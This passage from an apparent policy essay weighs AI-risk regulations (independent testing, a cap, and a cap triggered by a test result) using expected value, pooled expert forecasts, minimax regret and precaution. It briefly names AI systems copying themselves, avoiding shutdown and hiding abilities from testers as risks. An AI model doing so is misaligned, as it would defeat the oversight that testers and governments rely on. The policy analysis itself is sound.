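| Testing | +$17 billion | +$95 billion | +$605 billion |
| Cap | −$460 billion | −$200 billion | +$1,500 billion |

The government could pool the three estimates into one credence and choose the policy with the higher expected value. The mean of the estimates is 7.8%, which makes the cap worth $280 billion and testing $239 billion, so the cap is narrowly better. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds instead gives 3.05%, which makes testing worth about $96 billion and gives the cap an expected net loss of about $195 billion. Because the policy depends on the pooling rule, the government should choose and defend the rule before anyone works out which policy it favours.

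One rule is to choose a policy that does well across the whole range of estimates. Testing is the only new policy that beats doing nothing under all three. It would gain $5 billion even if the risk were zero, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test of helping when the risk is negligible. Another version of the rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most the government could lose by not having chosen the best policy for the true risk. That is $1,500 billion for no new rules, $895 billion for testing and $477 billion for the cap, so this version picks the cap. It does so only because the 20% estimate is included, since testing is best under both of the others. Even a rule that avoids choosing a probability therefore requires a decision about which experts are credible enough to include.

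*Precaution.* In its moderate form, the precautionary principle says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Few people would object, but officials still need a probability to know what is cost-effective. A stricter form says to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. A catastrophe remains possible under all three policies, so their worst outcomes differ only in what else each policy costs or saves. Testing ranks first because it saves $5 billion in any case, and the cap ranks last because it costs $500 billion. The cap would rank last even if it cut the risk by 99%, which is an absurd result for a rule meant to be cautious. Strict precaution makes more sense when one option removes the danger entirely. Even then, people who think AI could prevent pandemics, or that restrictions would backfire,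 will see dangers on both sides.

The government can stage the measure by passing the cap now but bringing it into force only if an observable event occurs. One possible trigger is the crux from the adversarial collaboration, a finding by independent testers that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. In the earlier example, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% gave this finding a 20% chance and would raise their estimate to 0.4% if it occurred. A concerned participant who put the risk at 20% gave the finding a 60% chance and would raise their estimate to 24%.

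| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Cap now | 0.12% × 10% × $100 trillion − $500 billion = −$488 billion | 20% × 10% × $100 trillion − $500 billion = +$1,500 billion |
| Cap only if triggered | 20% × ($40 billion − $500 billion) = −$92 billion | 60% × ($2,400 billion − $500 billion) = +$1,140 billion |

Staging removes about four-fifths of the expected loss on the sceptic's figures and keeps about three-quarters of the expected gain on the concerned participant's. They still disagree about whether the cap is a good idea, but much less is at stake, and neither had to change her estimate.

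The concerned participant has good reason to bargain over the details. The figures assume that a late cap works as well as an early one. If a late cap cut the risk by only 5%, her expected gain would fall to $420 billion. A capable system might also hide its abilities from the testers, and the trigger would then fail when it mattered most. The trigger's wording needs as much care as that of a forecasting question, because companies will have money at stake in whether the event counts as having happened. The government should therefore name the testers and the test in advance, and say who decides if the result is unclear. It could also require the independent testing immediately, since the testing is worth its cost even at the sceptic's 0.12% and would supply the evidence for the trigger.
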